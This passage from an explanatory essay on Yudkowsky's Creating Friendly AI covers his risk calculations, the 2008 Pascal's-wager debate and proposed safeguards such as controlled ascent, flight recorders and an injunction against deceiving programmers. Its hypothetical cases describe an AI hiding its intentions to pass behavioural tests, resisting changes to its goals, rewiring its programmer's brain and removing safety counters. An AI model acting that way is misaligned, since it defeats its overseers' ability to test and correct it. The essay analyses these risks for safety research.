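| Can it change its own goals? | Not fully, and its training persists | Yes, in any way | Yes, once mature |
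| How many AIs are there? | One | Many, with different goals | No |
| If there are many, what can one bad AI do? | Little without a majority of the others | Severe damage, even if it is one among millions | Yes |
| Do the programmers understand the problem? | Completely | No, they make fundamental philosophical errors | He thought some error nearly certain |

The first three rows concern warning time. If an AI redesigns itself quickly and without help, programmers cannot count on inspecting each change or on learning of mistakes through experience. If takeoff can begin in a system without general intelligence, they cannot wait for signs of understanding before they add safeguards. Yudkowsky applied this to Eurisko, Lenat's self-modifying program. He thought Lenat took a real though tiny risk in switching it on, because the only safeguard was that such a program could not take off, and nobody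 yet knew that. If a takeoff lasts only hours, programmers have no time to intervene once it has begun.

Drastic change, in the fourth row, rules out any safeguard that works only while the AI is stupid or misinformed, because such a safeguard will fail when the AI learns better. The fifth row means that self-interest can't serve as a protection either. People who need one another's work have reasons to keep their bargains even if they dislike each other, but an AI with its own nanotechnology would have no such reasons.

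"Zero nonrecoverable errors" in the sixth row allows errors that can be corrected, so it is a less extreme demand than it looks. An AI may misunderstand an instruction and act on it, as long as it then accepts correction. It must not make a mistake after which it no longer accepts correction and nobody can force it to. Being able to pull the plug does not meet the requirement, because someone has to notice the problem first and still be able to reach the plug.

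The two rows on computers reflect Yudkowsky's wish for a safety margin. He wanted Friendliness to survive memory bits flipped by radiation and any number of programming errors. He reasoned that goals too fragile to withstand such faults would probably not survive the AI's redesign of its own mind either.

Testing is less reliable if an AI can hide its thoughts. Suppose that programmers are 90 per cent sure that their AI is Friendly, and that a Friendly AI would certainly pass a behavioural test. If half of all unFriendly AIs would fail, a pass raises the programmers' confidence to about 95 per cent. If an unFriendly AI would conceal its intentions and pass every time, their confidence should stay at 90 per cent however many tests they run. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a designer who makes the conservative assumption cannot rely on good behaviour under observation.

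The tenth row covers an AI that can rewrite its goals at will. While an AI is young, programmers can change it without giving reasons, and their changes will persist through inertia alone. Later, a change will last through repeated self-improvement only if the AI's beliefs about its goals include it.

The tables describe separate tests for a design. Yudkowsky did not offer them as one forecast, so the rows on numbers need not conflict with the earlier picture of a single AI that overpowers everyone. The final row may be the hardest to satisfy. An AI that faithfully preserves its programmers' goals will also preserve their philosophical mistakes, so he wanted one that could find and repair them.

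### What he assumed and what he believed

On the most important rows, Yudkowsky believed what he recommended assuming, so readers can easily mistake his safety margin for a prediction. He wrote that he pictured an extremely powerful AI after a very rapid takeoff because he thought it "actually the most likely scenario", as well as out of caution. A reader can reject that forecast and still accept the design assumption, just as an engineer can build for tanks without expecting any. The forecast still matters for other questions, such as whether a slower project has time to catch up.

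*What is Friendly AI?* says that it is conservative for a futurist to predict AI in thirty years, but for a Friendliness researcher to predict that people will need Friendly AI in five. The institute itself believed that someone could create true AI in ten years, which the article calls "confessedly unconservative". No such AI existed by 2011, which counts against the ten-year belief. It does not show that preparing for AI in five years was foolish, just as a year without a fire does not show that buying fire insurance was a waste.

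The bridge analogy is weaker in other respects. Nobody had a way to measure the strength of Friendliness as engineers measure the strength of steel. Yudkowsky also conceded that the problem is impossible under some assumptions. He was not sure that any amount of programming or training would leave lasting structures in a system that was stupid enough when it took off. And while weights on a bridge all lie on one scale, the demands on an AI do not, so an AI fit to look after humanity might be a nuisance in an office. In a later chapter, he admitted that a company would not want its data-mining system to argue with the chief executive that layoffs might be unFriendly.

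### How improbable a danger is worth preparing for

A traffic-control AI would hold the lives of a few million drivers and pedestrians in its hands, and a very powerful AI would hold everyone's. Yudkowsky concluded that a strict calculation would give a 0.1 per cent chance of the powerful AI the same weight as the certainty of the other. With the six billion people then alive, the sum is

0.001 × 6,000,000,000 = 6,000,000

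In expected deaths, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everybody equals the certain loss of six million people, about the scale of his traffic case. He said he was not a strictly arithmetical utilitarian, and used the comparison to show that people should consider the stakes as well as the probabilities when choosing which scenarios to prepare for.

The sum does not tell a designer how much to spend. For that one needs a rule that he did not write down, although it follows from the same way of reasoning. A precaution is worth its cost c when

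p × r × L > c

where p is the chance that the precaution is needed, r is the amount by which it then reduces the risk, and L is the loss. Take p as 0.1 per cent, r as 10 percentage points and L as six billion lives. The precaution is then worth up to 600,000 lives, which easily pays for some extra programming. It does not pay for much delay. If a superintelligence would end the 150,000 deaths a day that Yudkowsky counted in the *Principles*, 600,000 lives are four days' worth. With p at 10 per cent the same precaution would justify 400 days. All these inputs are illustrations, but the pattern does not depend on them. A very small probability can justify cheap work on design, while a long pause needs a probability that is not small at all.

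Yudkowsky thought Friendliness would take little work, predicting that even an all-out project would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on it as on the rest of the AI. *What is Friendly AI?* adds that timing matters, and compares the problem to the Y2K bug, which arose because programmers stored years as two digits. Using four digits from the start would have cost almost nothing, but adding them later was very expensive. No one had built either a general AI or a Friendly one, so the low estimate of the work was as much a guess as the probability of disaster.

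Yudkowsky took the Manhattan Project as his precedent. Its physicists had considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and before the first test they allegedly put the chance at three in a million, which would be an expected loss of 18,000 lives in a population of six billion. Three of them eventually wrote a paper with calculations to show that it could not happen. As far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had ever thought about Eurisko in this way, and he found that disturbing.

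He took his wider framework from Bostrom, who defined an existential risk as one that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom called a sudden extinction by accident or deliberate destruction a "Bang", and listed eleven of them from most to least probable. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, which implies that three other disasters were more likely but doesn't give a value for p.

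Yudkowsky used the list mainly as a warning against panic. He imagined someone choosing between a 20 per cent existential risk and a plan with a 5 per cent chance of eliminating the risk and a 95 per cent chance of raising it to 90 per cent. The plan sounds better to a person who finds every existential risk equally unacceptable, but its total risk is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 per cent, more than four times that of the alternative. He was thinking of people who would try to stop AI altogether, which he expected to fail.

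The same reasoning gives a rule for when to stop preparing. Yudkowsky wrote that builders might release a less than perfectly Friendly AI if waiting would add little safety compared with the danger of war, biological weapons or somebody else's unFriendly AI in the meantime. Suppose another year's work would cut the AI's risk from 10 per cent to 7, and the other dangers amount to 1 per cent a year. The builders should keep working. Once another year would cut the AI's risk by only half a percentage point, they should release it, even if the remaining risk is still several per cent. Yudkowsky's demand that the first system be right therefore allowed for some risk.

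### When several projects compete

The calculation changes if more than one project can produce a dangerous AI. Let q be the chance that any one of them fails to make its AI Friendly. If the failures are independent, the chance that all n projects succeed is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If each project independently has a 5 per cent chance of failure, the chance that all of them succeed is about 60 per cent for ten projects and 0.6 per cent for a hundred. For a hundred projects to match the 60 per cent, each would have to cut its chance of failure to about 0.5 per cent. The 5 per cent rate is an illustration, since nobody knew the real one.

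Yudkowsky made a similar comparison without the formula. He wrote that in a world with far more computing power than AI requires, humanity might survive if there were ten leading projects, "but not a hundred". He thought that ordinarily Friendliness would hardly slow a project down, and that the most advanced projects would have the most able researchers, who were the most likely to handle it well. But with excess computing power, crude methods such as directed evolution could match careful design. Work on Friendliness would then take up most of the programmers' effort, and any project that left it out would finish first. His remark is therefore about the temptation to skip Friendliness, whereas the formula describes projects that try to achieve it and fail, and would apply with or without excess computing power.

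It also assumes that every project gets a chance to do irreparable harm. Yudkowsky described this situation as flipping through a deck of cards until the ace of spades turns up. He imagined each new AI ruling its own separate community. Most are good, a few are bad but keep to themselves, and eventually one is an aggressor that takes over everyone who lacks impregnable defences. At a failure rate of 5 per cent, the first failure comes on average at the twentieth AI.

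His solution was for the first AI to be Friendly and to prevent the rest from doing harm, as the Sysop of his earlier messages would. If it could, only the first AI's failure rate would matter, and the chance of success would be 95 per cent whether there were ten projects or a hundred. This holds only if the first project to succeed is as careful as the average one. If the project that skips Friendliness is also the fastest, and has an even chance of disaster, humanity's chance is 50 per cent no matter how careful the others are. His solution would also stake everything on one system, which under the power premise could either prevent a disaster or cause one.

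It is also doubtful that the projects would succeed or fail independently. Projects that learn the same theory of Friendliness may all succeed or all fail together, and with perfect correlation the chance that they all succeed stays at 95 per cent. The institute hoped to spread its theory to other projects, which would make careless failures less common, but an error in the theory would then affect every project that used it. Yudkowsky acknowledged that it might be harmful for researchers to become fixated on one theory.

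He expected more computing power to make AI steadily easier to create, until a good hacker might manage it or it might even happen by accident. It would not make Friendliness easier, because that problem required understanding. He inferred that the best time to build a Friendly AI was soon after AI first became feasible, while only exceptional researchers could build one at all.

The conclusions do not stand or fall together, because each depends on different premises:

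| Conclusion | What it depends on | If that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human-equivalent AI is already dangerous | Very fast self-improvement | People have time to study near-human AIs |
| The first system matters more than later ones | Very fast self-improvement, and overwhelming power for the AI that gets there first | Every powerful system matters, and the danger grows with their number |
| Intelligence alone will not make an AI safe | Goals that come from design | A clever enough AI might become kind by itself |
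| Builders must get the goals right before takeoff | Errors that nobody can undo | Builders can learn from failures |
| An improbable danger deserves precautions | A very large loss, a low cost, and precautions that work | The effort would do more good elsewhere |
| Work on Friendliness should start early | Growing computing power that makes AI easier but not Friendliness | Waiting costs less |

The economist Robin Hanson's later objection to a fast, local takeoff applies mainly to the first two. Someone who accepts it could still believe that AIs will not become kind on their own and that the precautions are worth taking.

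### Is this Pascal's wager?

*Creating Friendly AI* describes the consequences of failure as "arbitrarily large", because they grow the further into the future one looks. This is a problem for the rule on precautions, since if L has no limit, p × r × L exceeds any cost, however small p is, and the probabilities no longer matter.

Readers raised this in October 2008 under Yudkowsky's blog post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). One, whom the others called Phil, compared the argument to Pascal's wager, in which any chance that Christianity is true makes belief the better bet because the reward is infinite. Phil argued that anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's reasoning must likewise support Friendly AI "whatever the probabilities are", because destroying the universe is so bad. He admitted that the parallel was exact only if the universe could support infinite computation. He also felt that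 Pascal's argument was invalid but could not say why.

Another commenter replied that Pascal's wager has two flaws that Friendly AI doesn't share. First, Pascal gave no strong reason to think Christianity more probable than an opposite religion in which only non-Christians are saved, so the infinities on each side cancel. Second, a person who accepts such wagers can be manipulated by anyone who makes up a large enough reward. The first point is convincing about the danger of unFriendly AI, because the premises describe how a disaster would happen and nobody had described an equally likely way for carelessness to save the world. It is less convincing about the remedy, because an attempt at Friendly AI could make things worse, for instance by delaying careful builders until careless ones win. In the rule above, r would then be negative, and a larger L would make the attempt look worse.

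A further reply gave a good answer to the charge that the probabilities do not matter. Asteroid impacts can also cause extinction, their risk is fairly easy to quantify, and there are clear ways to spend money on reducing it. If the risk from AI were low enough, the commenter wrote, one could neglect it in favour of such dangers. Phil said this argument only made him wonder why the world did not spend a tenth of its income on deflecting asteroids, or why anyone did anything except prevent extinction.

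A later comment in the same discussion rejected the answer about opposite religions. Its writer argued that if infinite rewards count at all, a hungry person must work out whether Jehovah or Zeus would approve before eating an apple, which is a crazy way to decide. The writer preferred to limit how valuable any outcome can be. If eternal bliss is less than a trillion times better than the apple, and the odds of either god are well below one in a trillion, the person can ignore both gods. A limit also protects the argument for Friendly AI from the objection, as long as the danger is not extremely improbable. The calculation with six billion lives already has such a limit, because it counts only people now alive. The same writer thought that Friendly AI shared the wager's other flaw, and reported that worry about what a future AI might do had incapacitated some people in the community.

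Another reader asked whether such reasoning would have held back every invention, since even the water-wheel had some chance of leading to humanity's downfall, and whether everyone would theorise until a heedless party went ahead. The rule partly resolves this. Nobody could describe how a water-wheel would end the world or what precaution would prevent it, so both p and r are close to zero. The risk that a heedless party goes ahead is a more serious problem, and Yudkowsky had made the same point in 2001 against people who wanted to ban AI.

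The AI researcher Shane Legg argued for partial safety in the same thread. He agreed that the first powerful AI was "likely to be the one that matters", so he wanted to make it as safe as possible, even if that was not very safe. He preferred a machine that would probably kill everyone to one that almost certainly would. Vladimir Nesov, in a reply that Yudkowsky praised, denied that partial safety was worth much. If a secret key is 150 bits long and you know 100 of them, he wrote, finding ten more at the last minute is useless unless you also find the other forty. Guessing forty unknown bits succeeds about once in a trillion tries.

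Legg and Nesov disagree about r, which matters more here than the size of the loss. If safety improves gradually with effort, precautions that take little effort are well worth taking even when the danger is improbable. If safety is like Nesov's key, such precautions barely reduce the risk, and only a complete solution is worth having, however much effort that turns out to require. Legg's view is closer to the practical advice in *Creating Friendly AI*, where Yudkowsky recommended even makeshift safeguards if they gave an AI some chance of getting through a takeoff safely.

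## The safeguards and policies proposed in 2001

Makeshift safeguards take up only a small part of *Creating Friendly AI*. Most of the book describes an AI that would help its programmers find and correct their own mistakes, including mistakes in its goals. In *"Friendly AI" now open for commentary*, a notice on the Foresight Institute's website, Yudkowsky called the April 2001 draft "the first specific proposal" for design features that would produce a benevolent AI.

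### Content, acquisition and structure

Yudkowsky divided the work into three problems. Content is getting an AI to make a particular decision correctly, acquisition is building an AI that can learn what Friendliness requires, and structure is building one that wants to learn it. He thought that acquisition was probably harder than structure in absolute terms, but that anyone who could build an AI intelligent enough to need Friendliness would already have solved the general problem of learning. He considered structure the only problem unique to Friendly AI, because nothing in ordinary AI research would make an AI apply its learning to Friendliness.

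His working assumption about content, which he called volition-based Friendliness, was that the AI should not cause pain, death or alteration that people do not want, should try to do something about these when it sees them, and should try to fulfil people's requests. He expected the programmers to get some details wrong, but with a good enough structure, someone acting on gut instinct might produce the same AI as an expert by answering its questions about hypothetical cases. The Alignment Forum's summary of the book also ranks content below an architecture that can recover from errors.

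He showed what structure adds by telling one story four times. A programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI prepares to turn the universe into copies of him. In the first version, the AI's goals are correct by definition, so it refuses to revise them because that would mean fewer copies. In the second, the AI has a higher goal of keeping the programmer satisfied with its goals, so it decides to rewire his brain to be satisfied with anything. In the third, it understands that its goals should come from what a sane programmer wants. It accepts the correction at once, but it has already converted the American Midwest. In the fourth, the AI asks first, because it remembers having been wrong about its goals before and recognizes that a ten-second delay does much less harm than destroying the Midwest by mistake.

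### Goals as estimates

The AI's refusal in the first story is rational, for the same reason the car-factory AI resisted a change from green to red. An AI that is certain of its goals judges any change to them by those same goals, so the change looks like a loss.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat its goals as hypotheses about what Friendliness really is, an approach he called external reference semantics. The programmers' statements are then evidence about Friendliness, much as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature. In his example, the AI is 90 per cent sure that an action is Friendly. It imagines 100,000 possible worlds and estimates what the programmer would say in each:

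| What the programmer does | Worlds where the action is Friendly | Worlds where it is unFriendly | Resulting chance that it is Friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls it Friendly | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| Calls it unFriendly | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| Says nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

One sentence from the programmer is enough to overturn a strong belief held by the AI. If the programmer says nothing about an action, the AI takes this as slight evidence that the action is good, because it expects the programmer to comment more often on bad actions than on good ones.

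An AI that thinks this way also has a reason to ask questions. In another of his examples, it has a 50 per cent chance of choosing correctly on its own and a 90 per cent chance if it asks. If a wrong choice would cost L and asking costs c, it should ask whenever

(0.9 − 0.5) × L > c

In the story of the Midwest, a mistake would cause an enormous loss, and asking the programmers takes ten seconds. The AI can see that asking makes it more likely to find the right answer, even if it doesn't yet know what that answer is. For the same reason, it should want to keep its access to the programmers and leave its present goals open to correction.

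The AI's uncertainty about its goals has to be about something outside the AI. If the programmers only attach numbers to the goals and let some signal adjust them, the AI may treat the signal as its true goal and try to control it, for example by rewiring the programmer's brain. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to distinguish Friendliness from its current description of Friendliness, just as a person who believes the sky is blue can know that changing the belief would not change the sky.

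An AI can be only as confident in what its programmers tell it as it is in the programmers themselves. A young AI believes its programmers are reliable because they told it so. If it later reads about human nature and concludes that there is a 0.2 per cent chance that they are deluded about everything, nothing they say can raise its confidence above 99.8 per cent. Yudkowsky did not think this would do much harm. He was more worried about deliberate lies. An AI that caught its programmers lying about something basic would have reason to doubt everything else they had taught it, including its methods for detecting errors. He also warned programmers not to exaggerate. If they claim 99 per cent confidence in each of 100 statements and only 95 turn out to be true, the AI will learn to read "99 per cent" as 95 per cent.

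Yudkowsky called a further limit the Bayesian Boundary. Once an AI can predict everything its programmers would say, hearing them say it adds no evidence, so the argument for asking them no longer applies. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would then do what they would have told it to do for valid reasons. This is safe only if the AI predicts them accurately and judges their reasons well, and by then it may be too advanced for them to check either.

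### Tracing an error to its cause

If the AI treats its programmers' statements as evidence, it can investigate what produced them. Yudkowsky called the principles and other influences behind a moral judgement "shapers". When a programmer approves of an action because of a sound principle and a false belief about the facts, the AI can keep the principle, correct the belief, and reach the conclusion that the programmer should have reached. If the programmer feels strongly about something but cannot fully explain why, the AI records an "anchor" to mark that there may be a good reason it has not found yet. He called this combination shaper/anchor semantics.

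Causal validity semantics, which Yudkowsky had called "causal rewrite semantics" in the April draft, applies the same idea to the AI's whole design. The AI treats its own code as evidence of what its programmers were trying to build. In his simplest example, the AI is typing "friendly" when a stray "q" appears after the "r". Nobody intended the "q" and there is no reason to think it an improvement, so the AI deletes it. It should treat a programming bug or a bit of memory flipped by radiation the same way.

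This also limits what programmers can force on an AI. Writing a craving for ice cream into the source code should have no more lasting effect than telling the AI in a typed message that it ought to want ice cream, because the AI would look for a reason in either case. If the programmers come to think that the whole theory, including causal validity, was a mistake, the AI should help them replace it.

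Yudkowsky hoped that two teams with different moral opinions would end up with the same AI, because each AI would trace its programmers' opinions back to what all humans have in common. He imagined laying everyone's preferences over one another. Selfish preferences would mostly cancel, since each favours a different person, while shared preferences for fairness would reinforce one another like the light waves in a laser. In his example, one child wants all of a candy bar and another wants to split it equally. He thought a fair division was half each, not a compromise between their demands that gave three-quarters to one and one-quarter to the other.

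But people also share prejudices, and a majority's dislike of a minority would add up just as fairness does. Yudkowsky expected the AI to discount judgements produced by hatred, fear or rationalisation. To do this, it would need a standard for telling good influences from bad, which would also come from humans. He accepted that this was partly circular and hoped that a large set of principles that could correct one another would be stable. He admitted to being "slightly shaky" on how a chain of valid causes could begin. He concluded that such an AI could handle any moral problem a human could, but called this conclusion "very tentative".

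### Injunctions and the AI's consent

A young AI that wants to be Friendly may still be unable to foresee the results of its actions. Yudkowsky proposed giving it injunctions, rules it follows even when its judgment of a particular case suggests otherwise. A person follows a similar rule by always leaving early for the airport, even when nothing seems likely to go wrong. An ethical injunction allows no exceptions, because the AI is more likely to break it by mistake than for a good reason.

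His main example was a rule never to hide actions or thoughts from the programmers. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a young AI became convinced a hundred times that it should deceive them, and was right twice and malfunctioning the other 98 times. An AI that accepts odds anything like these will want the rule to hold even when its future self feels sure an exception is justified. It will also want safeguards that its future self cannot remove, because a safeguard it could switch off whenever it felt justified would fail in most of the cases that matter.

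Yudkowsky did not want the rule to be permanent, since he could imagine good reasons for a superintelligence to hide something from him. He suggested letting an AI drop it on reaching "transhuman intelligence plus a healthy margin of error". He thought an AI might misjudge its own intelligence a little but would lack the human tendency to overestimate itself, which he regarded as a product of evolution. He had no AI on which to test this, and an AI that learned from human writing might pick up the tendency without evolving it.

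The main use of an injunction is to get a Friendly AI to help prepare for the possibility that it will go wrong later, since an injunction would not restrain an AI that had already stopped caring about Friendliness. One such preparation is a flight recorder, which stores every input with its exact timing where nobody can alter it. If the hardware is fully predictable, investigators could reconstruct the AI's mind at any moment and search for the thought "I shall now obscure my intentions". A rogue AI would then have to hide that thought from every analysis tool people might later invent. But replaying an AI's whole history would take as much computing power as running it did originally, and humans would have to write the analysis tools without its help. Yudkowsky expected that only very rich projects could afford this.

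In his less demanding version, the AI writes readable summaries of its thoughts to storage it cannot change. This works only if an intention to deceive appears in the summaries before the AI can act on it, and someone recognises it.

An AI that rewrites itself has to agree to such measures, because it will eventually find any restriction that serves no purpose it accepts. Programmers who impose one anyway will need a second restriction to protect the first and a third to protect the second, until every improvement in the AI's intelligence is a threat to them. Yudkowsky called this the "Adversarial Swamp". He proposed "unity of will" instead, in which the programmers and the AI judge the AI by the same standard, as if it were a third party. A Friendly AI would say that another new AI was untested and needed safeguards, and if it has no special attachment to itself, it should say the same about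 itself. When it disagrees with the programmers, it should complain as much as it can and then normally do as they decide, since a more mature AI could repair most of their mistakes.

This leaves the programmers with little protection if they get the AI's basic motivation wrong. Yudkowsky accepted this, writing, "If the AI doesn't want to be Friendly, you've already lost."

### Wisdom tournaments

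If programmers foresee a problem and build in the answer, they learn little about how their AI will handle problems they did not foresee. Yudkowsky proposed testing this with "wisdom tournaments", in which the AI works out how a weaker version of itself would have coped. For example, the AI might solve a moral problem again without the feature that the programmers added to deal with that problem. The AI has to find a general method that it could plausibly have had before anyone knew the answer, not just produce the right answer.

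The harsher tournaments would simulate an AI with unreliable hardware, random changes to its software, false information about facts and ethics, and an instinct to kill. If it stayed Friendly under these conditions, its builders could be more confident about the real AI. But running such an AI means creating what they fear, and Yudkowsky thought that isolating it inside a restricted program would add only one small barrier.

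He was not sure how to solve this. His best idea was for the main AI to imagine the altered mind's thoughts alongside its own, and to stop if the other mind began planning to escape or to influence it. It would have one layer of safeguards for problems twice as bad as expected and another for problems ten times as bad. If the first layer ever failed, the programmers should give up the tournaments, perhaps permanently.

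The method depends on the AI under test, which also runs the simulation and reports the result. A mostly Friendly AI could use the method to become more robust, but an unFriendly one could just report that it had passed. Yudkowsky reserved the dangerous tournaments for mature AIs that knew themselves well, so they would come too late to show whether a young AI could be trusted to reach maturity.

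### Controlled ascent

An AI may become capable of a hard takeoff before its programmers have taught it much about Friendliness. Under a safeguard called controlled ascent, the AI would slow its own improvement until the programmers catch up.

The simplest version does not require the AI to understand anything. Yudkowsky imagined a primitive program, much like Eurisko, that makes about 1,000 improvements to itself a day, such as finding a new rule of thumb. The program counts its improvements, and if the count reaches 50,000 within 24 hours, it alerts the programmers, saves its work and shuts down. It checks the count after every improvement because an hourly check could be far too late. At a million improvements an hour, the program would reach the limit in three minutes.

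A better version counts the improvements made since a programmer last looked at the system and approved it. At the normal rate, 50,000 improvements take fifty days, so the team could take a two-week holiday and return to only 14,000. At 10,000 an hour, someone would have to approve the system at least every five hours to keep it running at full speed.

An AI that can read its own code might take the counter for a bug and remove it. Yudkowsky therefore wanted a more mature AI to have controlled ascent as one of its own goals, and suggested these values:

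| Unwatched improvements | Value to the AI of further growth | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50,000 | +1,000 | Continues |
| 50,000 to 51,000 | −100 | Stops work whose only purpose is long-term growth, and calls the programmers |
| Over 51,000 | −10,000 | Goes into stasis until they arrive |

The small penalty lets the AI stay awake and carry on with other work. Suppose an improvement would help with a task worth +300. Its total value is +200 just after the first limit, so the AI may still make it, but −9,700 after the second, so the AI will not. Yudkowsky left room for another 1,000 improvements because some learning might continue automatically. The penalties apply only to further growth, so the AI has no reason to undo what it has already learned. For an AI of middling ability, he added an emergency shutdown at 51,050, written as ordinary code in case the goals fail.

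These numbers presuppose an AI that values self-improvement as a means to future Friendliness. An AI that valued growth for its own sake would not care that unwatched growth might make it unFriendly. The AI must also believe that it is fallible and that its programmers may notice errors it would miss, and its goals must have explicit values that the programmers can set. Yudkowsky thought external reference semantics and an ethical injunction would be enough for an AI to accept a request to slow down, even if it could not have worked out the reasons itself.

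The counter also gives a brilliant improvement the same weight as a trivial one, so an AI that reached general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements would not trigger it. Yudkowsky judged that the counter provided 90 per cent of the possible benefit for 10 per cent of the effort, and recommended it for every system that could repeatedly improve itself.

Once the AI had stopped, the programmers would have to keep the pause short, because less careful rivals could catch up and the AI might decide that repeated delays were only an excuse for loss of nerve. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" during a controlled ascent. He wanted a project that found itself in a takeoff to call the Singularity Institute's adviser on Friendliness, a post the institute hoped to create. To avoid a public panic, he wanted the adviser to tell nobody else, not even him.

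### The SIAI Guidelines and when to adopt each feature

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) put its recommendations to other projects in a separate document, the *SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*. According to Yudkowsky, the guidelines included design features that AIs might need in the near future. He wanted projects to build existing systems so that programmers could add the remaining features later. *Creating Friendly AI* gave the reasoning behind the recommendations. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) attacked the recommendations for neglecting politics.

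The book ties each feature to what an AI can do, since nobody knew in what year AIs would be able to do it:

| Feature | When an AI needs it |
|---|---|
| Improvements counter | As soon as it can repeatedly improve itself |
| External reference semantics | When it can resist changes to its goals, or realise that its goals give it a reason to |
| Shaper/anchor semantics | When its decisions depend on how the programmers know what is Friendly |
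| Causal validity semantics | When it can conceive that its programmers were fundamentally wrong, and this could do harm |
| All of these, with a tested and well-understood set of shapers | When it has any real general intelligence |

Yudkowsky advised a company that seriously expected its AI to surpass human intelligence to add each structural feature of Friendliness one stage before the AI needed it, and to start with the 10 per cent of Friendliness content that would provide 90 per cent of the benefit. The Singularity Institute intended to give its own AI as much Friendliness as the AI could use at every stage. The standard for companies was a concession to their budgets, and it relied on their noticing each stage in time. Yudkowsky admitted that a company following it would have "a lot of work to do" if a takeoff began unexpectedly, and that there might be no fast way to do it.

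### Regulation, relinquishment and selective support

Adopting these features was to be voluntary. Yudkowsky opposed regulation, mainly because he expected legislators to choose whichever safety theory sounded most plausible. Most of the proposals he had heard were for unbreakable rules, like the laws for robots in Isaac Asimov's stories. He thought such rules appealed to people because human promises are stronger when they are absolute. He also thought legislators would probably see an AI's ability to revise its goals as a loophole, although his whole design depended on it.

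Even a good theory would be hard to enforce. An inspector could check whether a self-copying nanotechnological device encrypts its blueprint, as the Foresight Institute's guidelines recommended, but would find it much harder to check whether programmers had been honest with an AI or whether it really shared their aims. Yudkowsky compared this to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, which is code divided into well-separated parts. A programmer who doesn't understand the idea can obey by writing code that only looks modular. Yudkowsky preferred informal pressure from people free to judge each project for themselves, perhaps using lists of features and tests.

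He conceded that a review board could do some good if at least one leading project was less competent than the board. He thought this unlikely to make up for the harm to the other projects, because he expected the best researchers to run the most advanced ones. But elsewhere in the book he feared that projects using directed evolution, which he considered unsafe, might have ten times the funding and hardware of their nearest rivals, and that this could outweigh the other researchers' greater ability. If money can put a careless project in the lead, the ability of the leading researchers is a poor substitute for outside review.

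Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, proposed relinquishment in a 2000 article in Wired, arguing that humanity should give up developing technologies that were too dangerous, including some forms of AI and nanotechnology. Yudkowsky objected to Joy's use of the word "we". He wrote that a humanity united enough to renounce AI could more easily end world hunger. He wanted to see the world give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses, before he would believe that it would give up advances in computing.

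He did see some sense in restricting the use of a technology such as human cloning, where a restriction could work even if some people broke it, because a few secret clinics would not change society much. But a single violation of a ban on AI could be decisive, and he expected a partial ban to favour whoever ignored it, as he had already argued about nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky's argument also depends heavily on his belief that growing computing power would make AI easier to build but no easier to make Friendly. On that view, a ban on AI research alone would gain nothing. If governments could also restrict computing power, a delay would give researchers time to work on Friendliness without making careless projects easier. Yudkowsky thought such a restriction politically impossible and did not discuss partial restrictions at length. He also attributed the appeal of relinquishment to panic,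 which may explain the policy's popularity but does not show that it is wrong.

Yudkowsky himself recommended selective support, which meant choosing the technology that should come first and helping it along. This works on any scale, whereas a ban has no effect without a great deal of political power. In practice, he wanted people to fund the Singularity Institute or other careful projects and to spread the theory of Friendly AI. The institute planned to hire a "Friendship Evangelist" who would advise other projects and could sign nondisclosure agreements with them. Yudkowsky, its only expert on the subject, could not sign them because he expected to lead the institute's own AI project. The institute therefore stood to gain money and influence from the policy it recommended, though this does not weaken the argument for it.

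Voluntary adoption is much more plausible if Friendliness adds little work. Yudkowsky estimates that it would take at most a tenth of the effort needed for the rest of the AI. If the rest takes 1,000 programmer-years, Friendliness adds at most 100, and a rival that leaves it out saves at most about 9 per cent of the total. Differences in funding and talent could easily be larger than that. If Friendliness took as much work as everything else, the rival would save half, and persuasion would probably not be enough. The estimate covers only programmers' time, not the cost of the flight recorder's hardware.

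### A design for goals that programmers can read

No known working system has used this architecture. Yudkowsky expected its theory of moral reasoning to "support a bit more weight" after a year or two, once people were building research versions. In 2001 he could only reason about how an AI with the right features would behave, and several of his safeguards depend on the AI already being mostly Friendly.

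The design also assumes that programmers can find and edit an AI's goals. Yudkowsky warned readers not to take the neat boxes in his diagrams literally, since a real goal might be a mass of memories and concepts. Still, he thought external reference semantics would be fairly easy to add to any AI with a "declarative" goal system, meaning one with explicitly stated goals. Controlled ascent also requires somewhere to put the −100. Present-day language models have no such place, because their developers train them by adjusting billions of numbers, and the resulting values are spread through those numbers in ways that nobody can simply read or edit.

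Developers instead try to teach values through training. *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), for example, describes a document that Anthropic uses to train its general-access Claude models. An earlier version listed separate principles, but the new one mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Yudkowsky had likewise wanted an AI to learn the reasons behind its programmers' judgements, with a few injunctions for cases where its own reasoning might be faulty. This resemblance is not evidence that Anthropic took the idea from him.

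The two approaches differ over what should happen when an AI's ethics conflict with human oversight. In Yudkowsky's design, as the Alignment Forum notes, Friendliness is the only top-level goal, so the AI accepts correction because it calculates that this will make it Friendlier. Anthropic asks Claude to generally put safety before ethics when they conflict, because present models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic cannot set the priority of safety as a number in a goal system, so it has to train the model and then test whether the training worked.

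## From building soon to understanding first, 2002 to 2008

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had advised AI projects to add safeguards as they went. He had also accepted that builders might release an imperfect AI if waiting would gain them little, and he had wanted the Singularity Institute to start programming as soon as it had the money. Late in 2002 he concluded that nobody, including himself, knew enough to start.

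### The decision to stop

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky recalled reexamining the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and concluding that they would have killed everyone if anyone had built them. By then he saw a good outcome as a very small target in a very large space of possibilities, and he thought a builder without a precise understanding would almost certainly miss it.

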